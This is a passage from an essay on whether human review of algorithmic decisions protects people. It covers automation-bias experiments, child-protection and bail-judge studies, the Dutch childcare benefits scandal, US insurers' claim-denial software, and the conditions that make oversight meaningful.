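Later experiments support much of Green's pessimism. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) asked 528 people to choose applicants for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. The researchers made the main candidates about equally qualified and indicated their race through names and club memberships.

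In a study reported by the University of Washington (2025), participants who had no AI, or a neutral one, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. They resisted only slightly when the bias was severe. Some followed biased recommendations they considered poor or unimportant.

But a recruiter choosing between two equally good candidates has no obvious reason to reject the AI's choice. The bias may become clear only when someone compares many choices, so a reviewer who looks at one vacancy at a time could easily miss it.

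Experienced professionals did not do much better. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each was shown 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a trust game, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

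One group worked alone. Another received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Professionals were still just as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. Those who worked alone tended to favour women, while those with the biased AI discriminated against women and Italians.

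The same professionals also often failed to follow good advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI, and this was true of the fair AI too. Their decisions were therefore influenced by some of an AI's bias without gaining much from its accuracy.

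A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 percent with correct suggestions to 46 percent with wrong ones.

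Other research on experts is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and people paid by the task have little reason to check carefully. Studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker bias or none.

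### Social workers and judges

The strongest evidence that human discretion can protect people comes from an American child-protection agency. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial there with a sample of 4,681. Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers read new reports of abuse or neglect and decided which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The teams were free to ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73 percent of the decisions when it was available.

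Children in the group with scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to search for a family's history and could concentrate on recent changes, such as who was living in the home. They also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, whom workers without the tool had investigated unusually often.

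Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This finding is less certain than the effect on injuries because the agency could not legally let the algorithm decide, so the researchers had to estimate how it would have done.

At another child-protection agency, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave some families the wrong risk score. In a 2020 study, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that call screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. The screeners could compare the score with the allegations and the family's records.

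Judges have a weaker record. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. Those who did better seem to have used relevant information the algorithm lacked. An appeal to a judge would therefore probably make the prediction worse, unless it went to one of the best judges.

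A judge may, however, have good reason to depart from a score. When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges gave young defendants lighter sentences despite their high scores, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). Young people reoffend more often, but many judges also think they are less to blame, which the score did not measure. Overrides linked to race were harder to defend, and *Man and machine* lists race among the factors that predicted when Virginia's judges would depart from the advice.

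### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials reviewed childcare benefit applications selected by software but had almost no way to tell whether the selections were justified. From 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning program to score applications by their risk of error or fraud. Being a non-Dutch national could raise the score. An official manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the official received no information about why the program had selected an application.

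An official who opens the file of a mother with two children in day care might know that the computer flagged her as a risk, but not that her nationality contributed to the flag. He may then take any missing receipt to be the reason she was flagged. If he knew about the role of her nationality, he could object that nationality is not evidence of fraud, but without that information his review can only add to the suspicion.

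Under the law as it was interpreted, a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs might have to repay the benefit for the entire year, so a gap of a few hundred euros could become a debt of tens of thousands. Families lost their homes, and some parents lost jobs or relationships. Many parents also failed in court, because the country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

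In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised that it had treated a group of several hundred parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. She was competent and well informed, but she did not have the power to make the agency change course.

A parliamentary inquiry described the affair in December 2020 as an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. The Dutch data-protection authority later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Officials also pursued groups of parents on their own initiative, and the repayment rules would have ruined some families anyway, so the algorithm did not cause all the harm. But tens of thousands of parents suffered even though people examined files, heard objections and judged appeals.

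### Health insurers in the United States

The health insurer Cigna gave its doctors more authority but very little time. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a Cigna program that compared a patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments the company considered appropriate. If the two did not match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could refuse a whole batch of claims without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

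At that speed, 300,000 reviews take about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that he could submit 50 refusals in ten seconds. Cigna replied that PXDX was a simple sorting program and not AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that it did not deny care, since patients had already been treated. These patients could still face an unexpected bill.

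In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a class action over PXDX continue. A similar case in Minnesota concerns nH Predict, a program that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The families who sued say that UnitedHealth cut off payment based on these estimates. They allege that more than 90 percent of appeals against these refusals succeed, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. UnitedHealth says the program guides carers and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 the judge let the claims for breach of contract continue but dismissed several others. Neither ruling decided whether the insurers had acted unlawfully.

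Broader figures show that getting a refusal reversed depends heavily on whether patients appeal. According to the health-research organization KFF, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the federal health plan for older Americans, wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorization in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7 percent of those appealed. Insurers therefore reversed about 306,000 refusals on appeal, just under one in ten.

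People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the insurers were probably wrong less often about people who did not. But if only a quarter of the refusals that went unappealed were wrong, about 700,000 wrong refusals were never corrected, more than twice as many as were corrected on appeal. The figures do not show how many of these decisions involved software.

### Who takes the blame?

Yeung's term "moral crumple zone" comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. It describes a person who protects an automated system and the company behind it by taking the blame, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which the public focused on the pilots even though the automation had contributed to their confusion.

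A welfare clerk could be in the same position. Suppose a program recommends stopping a man's benefit, the clerk has two minutes to decide, and her screen shows no reasons. She approves, and he loses his flat. The agency can point to her name on the decision, although it chose the program, set the time limit and designed the screen. The blame can then fall on her instead of the people who could prevent the next mistake. The EU's data-protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns organizations against adding a human to a process as a way to deflect accountability.

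Some careless reviewers are partly responsible for the harm, rather than crumple zones who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Cigna's doctors were highly trained, and their signatures had legal force. A doctor who signs thousands of refusals unread shares responsibility with the company that encouraged it. In the Dutch case, ministers also faced political consequences, so the officials who handled the files did not take all the blame.

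### Three forms of review

An organization can review every case, review a case when someone objects, or audit the system as a whole. Each can catch failures that the others tend to miss.

| Form | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review of every case | An error that is visible in the person's file, before it does harm | Patterns across many files, and facts that nobody put in the file |
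| Review on request | Facts that the affected person knows and the organization does not | Errors affecting people who do not know about them or cannot face an appeal |
| Audit of the whole system | A faulty rule, or more errors for one group than another | A mistake about one unusual person |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example from recruitment. One program transcribes applicants' spoken answers and another evaluates them, but the transcription is less accurate for some applicants. A recruiter who notices a garbled transcript can ignore the evaluation and assess the applicant herself. Someone who monitors all the interviews can discover that the errors mostly affect people with a particular accent, and switch the program off. An applicant who asks for a review can explain what she said, if she learns that the transcript was wrong.

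Reviewing "every case" often protects fewer people than it seems to. Employers may let AI screen applicants first and have a recruiter choose among those who remain. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) points out that no human then sees the people the AI rejected. A recruiter could carefully examine every application she receives and never correct a wrongful rejection. Applicants in the paper's experiment preferred a system in which AI only made suggestions and a person made the decision.

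Checking only the cases that software flags has the same weakness. In the simulation of American food aid, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* compared reviewing only flagged cases with reviewing flagged cases and also doing ordinary checks. If the AI caught 60 percent of the errors detectable by AI, 17 jurisdictions met their error-reduction targets by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met them by adding ordinary checks. Ordinary checks can find mistakes in files that the AI did not flag.

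People also can't appeal a decision they don't know about. In the child-protection trial, families whom the agency chose not to investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them. That spares innocent parents distress, but it also leaves nobody to appeal on behalf of an endangered child. Only later checks, such as a comparison with hospital records, could show that the agency was overlooking such children.

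Auditors could have discovered the Dutch program's use of nationality without thousands of parents having to complain first. But to determine whether a particular mother owed money, an official would still have had to look at her receipts and listen to her. The three forms fit the different positions in which Adams-Prassl would place people, and an agency that makes consequential decisions has reason to use more than one.

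### What makes a review meaningful?

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group called for stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards where AI is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Their statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, also recommends independent evaluations, incident reporting and learning from near misses, which would support audits as well as reviews of individual cases. That month, Europol's fundamental-rights officer acknowledged that genuine human oversight was becoming harder to ensure, according to Fakti.bg's *Vigenin*.

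DG Humana's commentary on the statement, *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), describes a hypothetical housing clerk who has 40 minutes to check a ranked list of 200 applicants. She may move any name, but she has 12 seconds for each applicant and cannot see what the ranking left out, so her authority is of little use. Writers on oversight usually say a reviewer needs a combination of time, information, competence, authority, independence, and freedom from punishment for disagreeing. The evidence for these conditions is uneven.

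Time matters partly because disagreeing with an AI tends to take longer than agreeing. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to enter a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures than those who did not. The officials who checked food-aid applications in Telangana faced a similar imbalance, although the study's task did not involve decisions about people. An agency could remove the imbalance by asking reviewers for a short reason whether they agree or disagree.

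Explanations can help a reviewer find a mistake, but evidence that the machine did not use gives her a better chance of recognizing one. The social workers could compare the caller's allegations with the score. The professionals in Italy and Germany had an explanation of how much each characteristic had contributed to the AI's grade and a warning about discrimination, but the biased AI still influenced them. Quotations from the case files, like those Worledge and colleagues gave their reviewers, also let people check the AI's claims against the documents.

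Researchers have tested some aspects of competence. Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its mistakes than those who liked automation. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, taking a test of unconscious associations before choosing candidates made participants 13 percent more likely to select people who did not fit racial stereotypes about a job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the AI is known to be wrong. This seems more useful than a general warning because it lets reviewers practise the task.

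Authority means that the reviewer's decision takes effect. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) points out that a doctor does not have meaningful control if she rejects an AI's diagnosis but the hospital's software keeps it. The child-protection teams had full authority with or without scores, so the trial does not show how much authority contributed to the success of the teams with scores.

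There is less experimental evidence on independence. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed some of their participants afterwards and found that they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A loan officer who thinks this way may recognize that a score is unfair and still apply it. Cigna refused to pay for a blood test for one of its patients, the doctor Nick van Terheyden, and the refusal was reversed only after an outside reviewer considered it. One case proves little, but an outside reviewer does not work for the company that saves money by refusing to pay.

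Pressure from an employer can defeat the other conditions. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that the UnitedHealth subsidiary told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm had predicted, and that those who did not risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. A case manager could know that a woman was too weak to climb her own stairs and have almost no freedom to extend her stay. None of the experiments described here punished participants for disagreeing, so they may overstate how well review works in such workplaces. Rewards do not necessarily solve the problem either, since Beck and colleagues found that bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

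An agency could test how effective its reviewers are by adding files with known mistakes to their ordinary work, before any decision takes effect, and counting how many mistakes they catch and how many sound recommendations they wrongly reverse. If officials catch 20 of 100 planted errors, the agency could give them more time or better information and repeat the test to see whether the change helped. Green wants governments to provide this kind of evidence before they tell people that a human will protect them.
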